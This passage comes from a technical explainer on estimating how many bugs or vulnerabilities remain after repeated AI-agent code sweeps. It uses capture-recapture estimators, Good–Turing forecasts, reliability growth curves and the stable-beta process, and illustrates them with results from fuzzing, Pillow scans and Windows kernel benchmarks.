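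If p varies, the expected number missed is at least that large, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An instance with a tiny p will almost certainly be missed, but it adds very little to the expected number of singletons and even less to that of doubletons. Chao2 therefore estimates the smallest total consistent with the counts.

The table gives the average counts after ten passes for the application with ten easy and ten hard instances, and for one that also has ten very hard instances, each of which only one pass in a thousand would report.

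| | Ten easy, ten hard | The same, plus ten very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct instances found | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Singletons | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Doubletons | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Estimate from ab/c, using two passes | 11 | 11 |
| Estimate from Chao2, using ten passes | 20 | 20 |
| True total | 20 | 30 |

Chao2 accounts for the ordinary hard instances much better than ab/c does, because after ten passes the easy ones no longer affect f1 or f2. But the very hard instances barely affect the counts, so neither formula accounts for them.

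The next run's yield should also be roughly f1/m, the number of singletons divided by the number of runs. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Any of the m runs could have come last, and its yield would then have been the findings that it alone reported. The average of these yields over the m runs is f1/m. The next run should add slightly less, because yields tend to fall.

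*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) uses this relation to measure the benefit of repeated code reviews. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 110 small Python programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Eight reviews flagged 33 of the programs, 17 of them in only one review. The eighth review therefore added 17/8, or about two programs, on average.

Many instances can remain even when the forecast is low. The ten very hard instances in the table would together add only about 0.01 to the expected yield of an eleventh pass.

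### Ten identical scans of Pillow

Wu and colleagues' scans of the image library Pillow show how differently these formulas behave on the same data. Their system gave the same 8,115 candidates to gpt-5-mini ten times. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings, averaging about 134, so from the totals alone the scans would seem to largely agree.

The ten scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in only one. Some findings were clearly easier to detect than others. A typical scan reported 55% of the 243, so if all had been equally likely to appear, on average fewer than one would have appeared in all ten scans.

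| Scans | Distinct findings, on average | Share of the ten-scan total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 86% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

Scans produced 134 findings on average, and a second scan added an average of 32 new ones, so two average scans had about 102 in common. Pólya's formula then estimates the total as 134 × 134 / 102, or about 176, but three scans together had already found more than that.

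Chao2 does better with all ten scans. Wu and colleagues report an estimate of about 302, which implies that about 23 findings appeared in exactly two scans. By that estimate, the ten scans had found 80% of what this system would eventually report, leaving about 59 to find. The usual formula for the sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 273 to 361.

The uncertainty is greater than that range indicates, because verdicts within a batch tended to change together. All 509 candidates on which the scans disagreed came from 153 of the 1,345 batches, so a change in how a scan judged one batch could create or remove several singletons at once.

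Ten scans produced 55 singletons, which are findings that only one scan reported, so an eleventh scan should add five or six findings. The tenth scan had added only one. A team watching just the latest yield might have concluded that the search was nearly finished, although other scans had each contributed up to ten singletons. The singleton count is a steadier guide because it draws on all the runs, but it doesn't determine whether five more findings would justify another scan.

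### Repeated scans of small web applications

The security company Snyk measured repeatability across several models. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, gave ten small JavaScript applications to five configurations of Claude, five times each. They compared the findings with those of Snyk's own scanner, which always gives the same output for the same code. The models also produced 161 distinct findings that matched nothing on the scanner's list:

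| Runs that reported the finding | Unmatched findings |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80 |
| 2 of 5 | 24 |
| 3 of 5 | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 22 |

The Chao2 estimate of the total is 161 + 0.8 × 80² / (2 × 24), or about 268 findings. Another run of every configuration on every application should add 80/5 = 16 new findings.

These figures are only an illustration, because the counts pool ten applications and five configurations. If two configurations reported the same flaw, it appears twice among the 161. Pooling also hides large differences between the configurations:

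| Configuration | Unmatched findings | Singletons | Expected yield of the next run | Average recall of the scanner's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 5 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 36 | 17 | 3.4 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 60 | 37 | 7.4 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 54 | 25 | 5.0 | 81% |

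Opus 4.6 at medium effort had no singletons, so the formulas predict that more runs would find nothing new. Yet it missed more of the scanner's findings than any other configuration. Sonnet's runs agreed with each other much less but found more of the scanner's list. Some of Sonnet's extra findings were surely false, and the scanner's list is incomplete. Tal and colleagues also counted a match whenever the type of flaw was right, regardless of where in the application it was. Even so, close agreement between runs clearly did not indicate high recall.

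### How the estimates have performed in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these estimators to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. Böhme treats each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught and each behaviour of the software as a species. In one example, the species are paths, or routes through the code, and a singleton is a path that only one input has taken. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library:

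| Time | Paths found | Singletons | Doubletons | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 1 week | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

The estimates come from Chao1, which is similar to Chao2 but for single observations. If the figure after a week is about right, the first estimate was 18% too high. The second was too low, since the fuzzer later found more paths than the estimated total. After 24 hours it appeared to have found 98% of the paths, but the true share was at most about 95%.

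The estimator should err on the low side, but at 12 hours it probably came out too high because AFL changes its search as it goes. AFL builds new inputs from old ones that reached new paths, so it soon revisits many of the singletons. The argument for a lower bound assumes that detection probabilities stay the same. A harness that puts earlier findings into later prompts also breaks that assumption.

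The forecast of new discoveries was steadier. Dividing the singletons by the number of inputs gives the chance that the next input reaches a new path. That chance fell from 7 in a million at 12 hours to 0.8 in a million at 24 hours. The time since the last new path also fell, from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which wrongly suggested that discovery had sped up. Böhme tested the methods on six programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and reports fairly small errors that shrank as the number of inputs grew.

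Later evidence is less favourable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study that used the same family of estimators to predict how many deliberately altered versions of a program its tests could detect. The estimates proved unreliable because they depended on whether one sample was, for example, a single test method or a whole class of tests, a choice that should make little difference.

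Liyanage and colleagues therefore planned a more thorough test, but their paper describes only the method, without results. They proposed to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, in which they would know which code an input can reach, and to compare 12 estimators against the true totals. They would also check, on 32 real programs whose true totals are unknown, whether an estimate changes when they group the inputs into longer or shorter periods.

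A team can check its own runs in a similar way by merging them in pairs and recalculating. If the ten original runs and the five merged ones give very different totals, the team shouldn't rely on either total. Liyanage and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that a fuzzer can stop once there are at least as many doubletons as singletons. At that point, the Chao2 estimate of the number still missing is no more than about half the number of singletons. The Pillow scans were far from meeting this condition, with 55 singletons and about 23 doubletons.

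*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing idea to releasing software. Each encounter between a trial user and a defect counts as one observation. The number of defects encountered exactly once, divided by the number of observations, estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a defect nobody has reported. This suits a release decision better than a count of defects, because one fault on the sign-in screen can affect more people than ten in an obscure menu.

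The estimate f1/m is an upper bound only on average. In simulations with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it averaged 29.3%, while the true chance averaged 27.7%. But it was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of individual simulations, rising to 89% with 100 observations. For a team with a handful of runs, f1/m is therefore not a safe upper limit on what the next run will find.

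Software engineers have also applied capture-recapture to code inspection, using independent inspectors' lists of defects. According to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, later researchers used reports from users instead and conceded that their method gives no information about defects that cause trouble too rarely for anyone to report them. Every estimate based on overlap has the same problem.

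### What the estimated total includes

These formulas estimate the size of the reachable population, meaning everything this agent and harness would report if they ran without limit. That population can leave out many real instances because runs of the same model share blind spots. An instance that no run can detect affects neither the overlap nor the number of singletons.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's data make it possible to see how large the gap can be. They ran each of their 24 configurations twice and kept only security flaws that passed an independent review, including a working demonstration for each new one. False findings therefore should not distort the counts much. Pólya's formula gives the following totals for five of the configurations:

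| Configuration | First run | Second run | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108 | 84 | 62 | 146 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

The 24 configurations together found 265 confirmed flaws, well above the estimate from any one of them. Gemma's estimate is the most misleading, because its second run repeated everything in the first. The formula therefore gives an estimate of zero remaining flaws, when there were at least 242. The true total is probably higher than 265, since other experiments on the same code confirmed 65 further problems, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

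Unequal detection probabilities cause some of the shortfall, and using more runs and Chao2 would partly correct for them. But the population of reachable flaws also depends on the harness. GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 confirmed flaws per run with a minimal prompt and 71.5 with a carefully designed one. An estimate from the minimal-prompt runs would have applied only to searches with that prompt.

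Dong's experiment, which used a known total of 110 faulty programs, shows the same problem. A curve fitted to GPT-5.6 Terra's eight reviews levels off at 31.5%, or about 35 programs, although Dong treats this figure as an extrapolation. But twenty reviews by three models flagged 53 programs, and forty reviews by six models flagged 78. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, and changed its verdict on only 3 of the 110 programs. Its eighth review added almost nothing, even though it had flagged only about 19 of the 110.

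Adding models helps only if the harness lets them look in different places. On Pillow, Wu and colleagues also gave the same list of candidates to six other models. No model reported more than four findings that the ten gpt-5-mini scans had missed. All of the models were limited to that list, which left out most of the flaws disclosed later.

The estimated total also includes false findings. In all 25 runs on one of Tal and colleagues' applications, the models reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query. The function they flagged only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. A false finding that appears in every run increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete.

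Occasional false findings have the opposite effect because they add singletons. In Dong's experiment, eight reviews flagged 24 of 150 programs that passed all their tests, and the twenty reviews by three models flagged 54. Some of these flags may have been right, since passing the tests doesn't prove a program is correct. Wu and colleagues didn't test their Pillow findings by running the code, so the estimate of 302 is not a count of vulnerabilities. When they tested findings from their scans of other projects, they rejected 1,099 of 2,125.

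A team can reduce this distortion by checking only the singletons and doubletons, because the estimated remainder depends only on their counts, f1 and f2. On Pillow, that would mean checking about 78 findings instead of 243. If 28 of the 55 singletons and 18 of the 23 doubletons turned out to be real, the estimated number still to find would fall from 59 to about 20. That estimate would cover only the real flaws that this system could eventually report.

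All of these calculations also assume a finite total, which is doubtful when new findings keep arriving at a steady rate.

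## Predicting future finds from the discovery curve

A software reliability growth model predicts future findings using only a record of how much searching came before each new finding. The team plots the number of distinct findings against search effort, fits a curve to the points and extends it. The extended curve estimates how many new findings the next few passes will add and, for some curves, how many exist in total. Unlike overlap estimates, which compare the findings of separate runs, this method also works for a sweep that runs as one long session.

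The models come from software testing. Engineers ran a program until it failed, fixed the defect that caused the failure, and ran it again. Longer gaps between failures showed that the program was becoming more reliable, which is where the word "growth" comes from. In a sweep, a new finding corresponds to a failure, and adding it to the list of known findings corresponds to the fix.

### Three curves and their assumptions

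Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first such models in 1972. *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986) describes it. In the model, a program starts with N defects, each of which independently causes failures at the same rate φ. Engineers remove each defect completely the first time it causes a failure, so the program fails at rate (N − i)φ after i repairs. With 20 defects and a φ of 0.05 per hour, the first failure takes an hour on average. The average wait for the next failure is two hours after ten repairs and 20 hours when only one defect remains.

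A given defect is still hidden after time t with probability e^(−φt), so the expected number found is N(1 − e^(−φt)) and the expected number remaining is Ne^(−φt). To fit the model, a program tries different values of N. For each one, the best φ is the number of failures divided by the total exposure, which is calculated by multiplying each gap between failures by the number of defects present during that gap and adding the results. The program keeps the N that makes the observed gaps most probable.

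In *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, Goel and Okumoto (1979) treat failures as random events whose average rate changes over time. Let m(t) be the expected number found by time t, and a the expected total. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the expected number left, then dm/dt = b(a − m), where b is a constant. The solution is m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), so the expected number left is ae^(−bt). The curve has the same shape as Jelinski and Moranda's, but the total is now random with a Poisson distribution, so the chance that nothing remains is exp(−ae^(−bt)).

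*A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (Musa and Okumoto, 1984) presents a model that suits defects that differ in difficulty. Searchers tend to find the easy ones first, so the rate of discovery falls quickly at the start and slowly later. In the model, the rate falls by a fixed proportion with each expected finding, so that dm/dt = λe^(−θm), where m is the expected number of findings by time t and λ is the initial rate. A θ of 0.02 means that each finding lowers the rate by about 2%. Rearranging this as e^(θm) dm = λ dt and integrating gives e^(θm) = 1 + λθt, and therefore m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt), which has no upper limit.

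| Model | Difficulty of the defects | Total | Expected remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | All the same | Fixed but unknown, N | Ne^(−φt) |
| Goel–Okumoto | All the same | Random, with mean a | ae^(−bt) |
| Musa–Okumoto | Varies widely | No finite total | None to calculate |

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, shows that all three belong to one family. Every model in the family assumes that each defect causes failures at its own constant rate, independently of the others, and disappears after its first failure. Miller expects these assumptions to hold only approximately. In experiments at NASA, a program with two bugs could fail more often than their separate rates would predict. The rates also won't stay constant if the program's inputs change systematically over time.

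The least realistic assumption is that all defects are equally hard to find. Miller cites debugging experiments in which the rates of successive defects fell by a constant factor. If that factor is two, reaching each further defect takes about twice as much total effort, so the number found grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. Miller notes that a model with infinitely many defects can conveniently approximate a program with a large finite number.

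### Both curves on the Pillow scans

The ten identical scans of Pillow by Wu and colleagues allow a simple comparison between the exponential curve of Goel and Okumoto and the logarithmic curve of Musa and Okumoto. Each curve has two parameters, so both can exactly match the averages after one scan and after two, and the later points show which curve predicts better.

For the exponential curve, the second scan's yield divided by the first's is e^(−b) = 32/134, or about 0.239. The total a is then 134/(1 − 0.239), or about 176. For the logarithmic curve, the fitted values are θ ≈ 0.0207 and λ ≈ 723 findings per scan.

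| Scans | Distinct findings, on average | Exponential prediction | Logarithmic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 134 (fitted) | 134 (fitted) |
| 2 | 166 | 166 (fitted) | 166 (fitted) |
| 3 | 184 | 174 | 185 |
| 5 | 208 | 176 | 209 |
| 10 | 243 | 176 | 243 |

The exponential curve fails at the third scan. By the fifth, it predicts that only about 0.1 findings remain, but five more scans added 35. The logarithmic curve stays within about one finding of the observed average through ten scans. For these scans, it implies that each doubling adds about 33 findings. Going from one scan to two added 32, and from five to ten added 35.

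These data come from a single target and are unusually smooth. Each point averages many combinations of the same ten scans, so even the first two points reflect all ten. A team with only two scans would have noisier numbers. If the second scan had added 27 findings instead of 32, the logarithmic forecast for ten scans would have been about 225, and if it had added 37, about 261.

If findings follow the logarithmic curve, a rule that stops the search after a run of empty scans would take effect late. After the first few scans, the expected yield of scan number t is about 48/t, which is about five at the tenth scan and falls to one near the 48th. Some earlier scans may be empty by chance. If yields vary randomly around the curve, as the model assumes, a rule that requires two empty scans in a row has an even chance of stopping the search by about the 40th scan. By then the curve predicts about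 310 findings, 67 more than after ten scans.

That forecast conflicts with the overlap estimate from the same scans, which puts the total at about 302. The logarithmic curve passes 302 near the 35th scan and keeps rising. Ten scans are too few to show which is right, but the two methods give similar predictions for the next scan. The curve implies between four and five new findings, and the number of singletons implies five or six.

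### How the forecasts have turned out

In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) warn that different models can give very different answers about the same software. They give users ways to choose the most appropriate model for a particular set of data, rather than naming a best one. In a thesis from the same year, Abdel-Ghaly applies about ten models to 18 sets of failure times and concludes that no model can be trusted everywhere, because their accuracy varies. The Jelinski–Moranda model, fitted in the usual way, has an especially poor record. Some other models have predicted quite well, and at least one computer manufacturer got reasonable forecasts of the defects its customers would later encounter.

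Early fits are unstable because a short stretch of the curve gives little information about where it ends. Suppose a team finds three defects after gaps of one, two and four hours. The best-fitting Jelinski–Moranda total is three, implying that none remain. If the last gap were two hours instead of four, the best-fitting total would be five. With gaps of two, two and one hours, it would be infinite. The model gives a finite total only when the gaps tend to lengthen, so Abdel-Ghaly relays the advice to check for this before fitting it.

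Even when there is a best-fitting total, other totals may fit nearly as well. In the example where the best-fitting total is five, an infinite total makes the observed gaps 91% as probable as a total of five does. Three findings are too few for any forecast, but longer records can have the same problem. On Pillow, the exponential curve levels off at 176 when fitted to the first two points and at about 250 when fitted to the averages after five and ten scans. A team refitting the curve after each scan would see the estimated total keep rising.

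Changes in effort also distort the curve. If half the testers go on holiday, fewer failures appear that month, and a statistical model that uses calendar dates will underestimate how many defects remain. In a sweep, the curve could flatten because the harness switched to a cheaper language model, or steepen because someone raised the reasoning effort.

The models also assume that engineers remove each defect perfectly, but a repair may fail or introduce a new defect. Some later models allow for this, but they have more parameters to estimate. Sweeping a frozen version of the code avoids the problem.

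A model that fits past data closely can still predict badly, so Abdel-Ghaly judges models by their predictions. One method in the thesis fits each model to the data up to some point, records the probability the model assigned to the next observation, and repeats this along the whole record. The model with the highest product of these probabilities has predicted best so far. A team running a sweep can use a simpler version. After each pass, it forecasts the next yield with both curves, then records the actual result beside the forecasts. On Pillow, the third scan would already have been evidence against the exponential curve.

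A model that forecasts the next pass or two well can still be wrong about the total. The exponential and logarithmic curves may differ by only a few findings on the next pass, but the exponential curve levels off at a finite total while the logarithmic curve grows without limit. The estimate of how many findings remain therefore depends largely on the choice of curve, and much less on the data.

### What to count as time

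Musa and Okumoto measured time by how long the program had been running, since software that isn't running can't fail. An agent's sweep has no equally obvious measure of time. The best unit represents about the same amount of searching each time.

For repeated scans of the same material, one scan is a good unit of effort. Wu and colleagues' ten scans each used between 679 million and 794 million tokens, so they took roughly equal effort. A pass over part of the code is a poor unit because some parts are larger or contain more defects.

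Measuring effort within a single long session requires a finer unit, such as tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, measure effort in output tokens, the tokens a model generates. They avoid clock time because it depends on how fast the provider runs the model, and input tokens because those depend on caching. Their agents looked for unknown flaws in 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to the source code. An agent could read a partial reconstruction of the code and run experiments on a virtual machine, and it had to support each report with a program that crashed the system.

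An output token still doesn't represent a fixed amount of searching. GPT-6 Sol generated about 2,700 tokens per experiment and Claude Opus 5 about 6,500, so the same number of tokens would represent different amounts of searching in a curve that combined their work. A single model may also use its early tokens for reading and its later ones for testing, which would bend the curve for reasons unrelated to how many flaws are left.

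The number of places examined can be a worse measure, though it seems more direct. The seven models that Kim and colleagues compared found flaws in 154 functions altogether. GLM 5.3 inspected 113 of these functions but reported flaws in only 13. Across all 84 searches, the number of functions an agent inspected was almost uncorrelated with the number of flaws it found (−0.04). The number of experiments was slightly more correlated (+0.29). These figures compare different models and components, so they don't rule out a closer relation within one search.

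Plotting finds against places examined is especially misleading during the first pass through a ledger. If the instances are spread evenly over 412 places, they will turn up at a steady rate until the list ends. A curve fitted after 200 places would show no sign of slowing and might imply an unlimited total, even though only 212 places remain in that pass. If the harness starts with the most complex files, the rate may fall only because the later files are simpler and contain fewer instances. A team should therefore start its curve only when it has complete rounds to plot. It should also start a new curve whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the reasoning effort.

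The discovery curve also has to count only new, valid finds. In successive thirds of its budget, Grok 4.7 submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports to Kim and colleagues' benchmark, but only 18, 6 and 1 of them described new, valid flaws. A curve of all reports would suggest that the search was still going well.

### Failures met in use and defects hunted on purpose

Reliability growth models were originally used to estimate how often a program will fail for its users. Abdel-Ghaly stresses that this failure rate is different from the number of defects left, and that the relation between the two is complicated. For example, a thousand defects that each cause one failure every thousand years will together cause about one failure a year, while a single defect that causes a failure every week will cause 52.

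The defects users find first depend on how they use the program. An agent reading the code finds different kinds of defects more easily. Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs in their benchmark into 33 types and compared what agents reported with what maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of agents' findings but 9.9% of maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 7.7% of agents' findings and 18.0% of fixes. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one operating system or software version, were less than half as common among agents' findings as among fixes.

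The researchers also checked whether agents tended to find the bugs that maintainers had fixed early or the ones fixed late. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they detected no preference in any of 27 runs. How soon maintainers notice a bug therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how easily an agent will find it.

A discovery curve forecasts the kind of discovery it records, so a low rate of user bug reports is poor evidence that a sweep will find little, and vice versa. A team deciding whether to release software needs a record of failures under realistic use, while a team deciding whether to run another pass needs a record of earlier passes.

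### Do defects run out?

If a program contains so many defects that finding a few hundred barely reduces the number left, the discovery curve won't level off within any reasonable budget. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to discover. Rescorla found no clear improvement in data from a public vulnerability database, even after making assumptions that favoured a benefit where possible.

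Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and 15 versions. They distinguished between vulnerabilities present from the start and those introduced in newer code. The original ones made up 62% of reported vulnerabilities, and people reported them less often over time. The decline was slow, with half of these flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years. New code kept adding vulnerabilities, which can hide the decline in a combined count. The decline could also partly reflect waning interest, since report dates don't show how hard people were looking.

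Paina and colleagues deal with part of that problem in their estimate of how many old bugs maintainers will eventually fix. The estimate covers 2,445 bugs in the 17 repositories in their benchmark that had at least 25 known bugs each. Because the pace of repair varied from 175 to 378 bug-fixing commits a month across these projects, they measured time in bug-fixing commits instead of days. They included commits that fixed only newer bugs, so that a shift of attention towards new code would show up as a slowdown in fixing old bugs.

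They fitted three curves. The exponential gives every remaining bug the same constant chance of being fixed by the next bug-fixing commit, as in the Jelinski–Moranda model. The Weibull lets that chance rise or fall over time, and the lognormal allows a much longer tail of bugs that take a very long time to fix. As a test, the researchers fitted each curve to the first half of each project's commits and compared its prediction with the 1,049 old bugs fixed in the second half. They then refitted the curves to all the data and extended them:

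| Curve | Predicted fixes in the second half (actual: 1,049) | Total within 5 years | Total within 10 years | Total ever fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

All three curves predicted too few late fixes. The exponential curve missed by 11.6% and the lognormal by 3.9%. Old bugs were therefore running out more slowly than the first half suggested. The test is fairly easy, because it uses the actual number of bugs from the whole period and checks only when maintainers fixed them.

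The curve that predicted best also gives the least believable total: 747,859 bugs in projects with about 1.1 million lines of code, or roughly two bugs for every three lines. Paina and colleagues don't treat the figure as a real count. They point out that a curve that stops at the end of the observation period would fit just as well, and would imply that maintainers will never fix another of these bugs. Eighteen months of data can support a rough five-year forecast if work continues at the same pace, but can't be used to set an upper limit on the total.

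In Kim and colleagues' Windows experiment, seven models worked as agents, each with a fixed budget of 3 million output tokens for each of the 12 components. The harness kept each agent working until the tokens ran out, so a flat curve can't be due to an agent deciding to stop early. The table gives the new flaws found in each third of the budget by the three models whose figures are available for every third. The forecasts come from fitting the exponential and logarithmic curves to the first two thirds.

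| Model | First third | Second third | Last third | Exponential forecast of the total | Logarithmic forecast of the total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 82 | 87 | 116 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 26 | 28 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 22 | 22 | 19 |

Both curves were slightly too high for Grok and DeepSeek and far too low for Sol. Sol's rise from 22 to 43 is a problem for the whole family of models that Miller describes, because their expected yield can only fall. A fixed set of flaws that each have a constant chance of discovery could produce such a rise only by luck. Luck is possible, because Kim and colleagues ran each AI model only once per component at the full budget. But when they repeated Sol's searches three times with two thirds of the budget, the highest and lowest totals differed by at most 21% of the average, so such a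 large jump is unlikely to be luck alone.

A more likely explanation is that Sol was learning. In a long session, an agent can come to understand the code and reuse tools it wrote earlier, so it may search more effectively per token later in the session. It may also reach a part of the code with many flaws late in the session. Three components that read disk images accounted for three quarters of all the flaws the models found. The paper doesn't test either explanation. Repeated scans in fresh sessions are less exposed to this problem, because the agent starts each one without knowledge from earlier scans.

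Grok had run out of flaws it could find in this set-up, so its curve looks like that of a search that has found nearly everything. The components still contained other flaws, since Sol found 116 in them with the same budget. Even the seven models together missed many. Security updates over the following nine months fixed at least 228 vulnerabilities that were present in the tested version, and the models' reports matched only 58 of those fixes.

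The limited overlap between models also suggests that many flaws remain to be found. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later, and more than one model found only 16 of them. When Kim and colleagues ran further searches with Sol and different analysis tools, they found another 76 flaws that still worked, 58 of which appeared in only one set of searches.

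## When new findings never run out

Some sweeps keep producing new findings no matter how many passes are run. On the PROBE benchmark, for example, the last five of ten GPT-5.6 Luna runs still raised the number of distinct findings from 5,689 to 7,472. Paina and colleagues also ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times and collected 15,233 distinct findings.

A count of new findings doesn't show whether the growth comes from real bugs that a run rarely notices, invented findings or unmerged duplicates.

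### Three models of the same ten runs

Paina and colleagues counted how many findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on, and fitted three models to those counts. In the simplest model, the pool of findings is fixed and every finding has the same probability of appearing in each run. The best fit for Luna is a pool of 7,577 findings and a probability of 0.348, which would leave only 105 findings undiscovered after ten runs.

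The second model also has a finite pool, but each finding has its own probability of being reported, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The third model, the stable-beta process, has no finite pool. It combines findings that nearly every run reports with an unlimited number of increasingly rare ones.

The table compares the three fits for Luna. The two middle columns follow from the fitted parameters.

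| Model | Pool size | Predicted in exactly one run | Predicted in all ten | Mismatch with the data (χ²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all | 7,577 | 560 | 0.2 | 1.7 million | below 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| Beta distribution | No usable estimate | 2,320 | 400 | 402 | about 10⁻⁸² |
| Stable-beta process | Infinite | 2,950 | 555 | 13.3 | 0.064 |

The p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the model were right. At the usual 5% level, the data reject the first two models but not the third. The results for Muse Spark were similar, with a p-value of 0.36 for the stable-beta process and practically zero for the others. The beta-distribution model gives no usable estimate of the pool size because its fit reached the limit the researchers set on one parameter. Without that limit, the fit would have kept adding rarer findings and moved towards the infinite model.

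### How the stable-beta process works

*Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior* (Teh and Görür, 2009) introduced the process. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) explains it with customers at a buffet that has infinitely many dishes. In an audit or sweep, the customers are runs and the dishes are findings. The first customer tries a random number of dishes, α on average. Each later customer tends to choose dishes that many earlier customers tried, and also tries a few new ones.

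Two more parameters, the concentration c and the discount σ, control those choices. After r runs, a finding that m of them reported has probability (m − σ)/(r + c) of appearing in the next. The concentration affects how much the runs overlap. The discount, which is between 0 and 1, lowers the probability of every finding already reported and allows for more new ones. With Luna's fitted values (α = 2,644, c = 0.254 and σ = 0.287), a finding that appeared in all ten runs has a 95% chance of appearing in the eleventh, and one that appeared once has a 7% chance.

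In symbols, the expected number of findings with reporting probability between p and p + dp is

C × p^(−1−σ) × (1 − p)^(c+σ−1) dp,

where C is a constant that makes the average run report α findings. The density rises so steeply near zero that the total number of findings is infinite. Each run still reports a finite number, because the rare findings almost never appear. By the Luna fit, about 2,000 findings have a reporting probability above one half, 5,200 above one tenth and 12,500 above one hundredth, and the number keeps rising as the threshold falls.

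The expected yield of run r + 1 is the yield of run r multiplied by (r − 1 + c + σ)/(r + c). Luna's second run should therefore add about 1,140 findings (2,644 × 0.541/1.254), and its third about 780. As r grows, the yields shrink roughly as r^(σ−1), so the total grows roughly as r^σ, without limit when σ is above zero. The fitted σ is 0.29 for Luna and 0.26 for Muse Spark.

| Luna runs | Distinct findings by the fit | Growth from the last doubling | Yield of the last run |
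|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,680 | – | 507 |
| 10 | 7,470 | 32% | 295 |
| 20 | 9,650 | 29% | 176 |
| 40 | 12,300 | 27% | 106 |
| 80 | 15,530 | 26% | 65 |

Each time the number of runs doubles, the total number of findings grows by a smaller percentage, which falls towards 22% (2^0.287 − 1) but never below it. The number of new findings still rises with each doubling, from about 1,800 between five and ten runs to 3,200 between 40 and 80. On the logarithmic curve that suited the Pillow scans, each doubling eventually adds a constant number of findings. Chao2, which estimates the smallest total consistent with the overlap between runs, would give about 11,000, and the fitted curve passes that total near the 29th run. An average repository would still gain a new finding per run until about the 410th, so a rule that waits for consecutive empty passes could take hundreds of runs to stop.

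Only the first two rows describe actual runs. The rest assume that the pattern seen in ten runs continues, and ten runs are weak evidence about the hundredth. A large finite pool of findings would fit the ten runs about equally well. If no finding had a reporting probability below 1 in 10,000, the Luna fit would imply a pool of about 54,000 findings instead of an infinite one. The expected number of distinct findings after ten runs would then fall by only about 22 out of 7,472, which is well within random variation. The data do support saying that the list was far from complete after ten runs and that the next few would add hundreds more findings.

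### Why an endless list must fill with false findings

An unchanging codebase contains a finite number of bugs, U, at least if one repair counts as one bug. A list of K distinct findings can include at most U real ones, so the false share is at least 1 − U/K. As K grows without limit, this share approaches one, meaning that almost all the findings are false.

It can take a very large number of runs to get near the limit. Suppose the 20 repositories contain 10,000 real bugs. The Luna fit passes 10,000 distinct findings at about the 22nd run, and from then on some must be false. It reaches 20,000 at about the 174th run, when at least half must be false. It would take around 35,000 runs to guarantee that at least 90% are false. The false share of a real list could rise much sooner, because the true findings don't necessarily come first.

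Nobody knows an upper limit for U, so the argument can't give a minimum false share for any actual list. Even the ten-year forecast of maintainers' fixes isn't an upper limit, because it leaves out real bugs that maintainers never fix.

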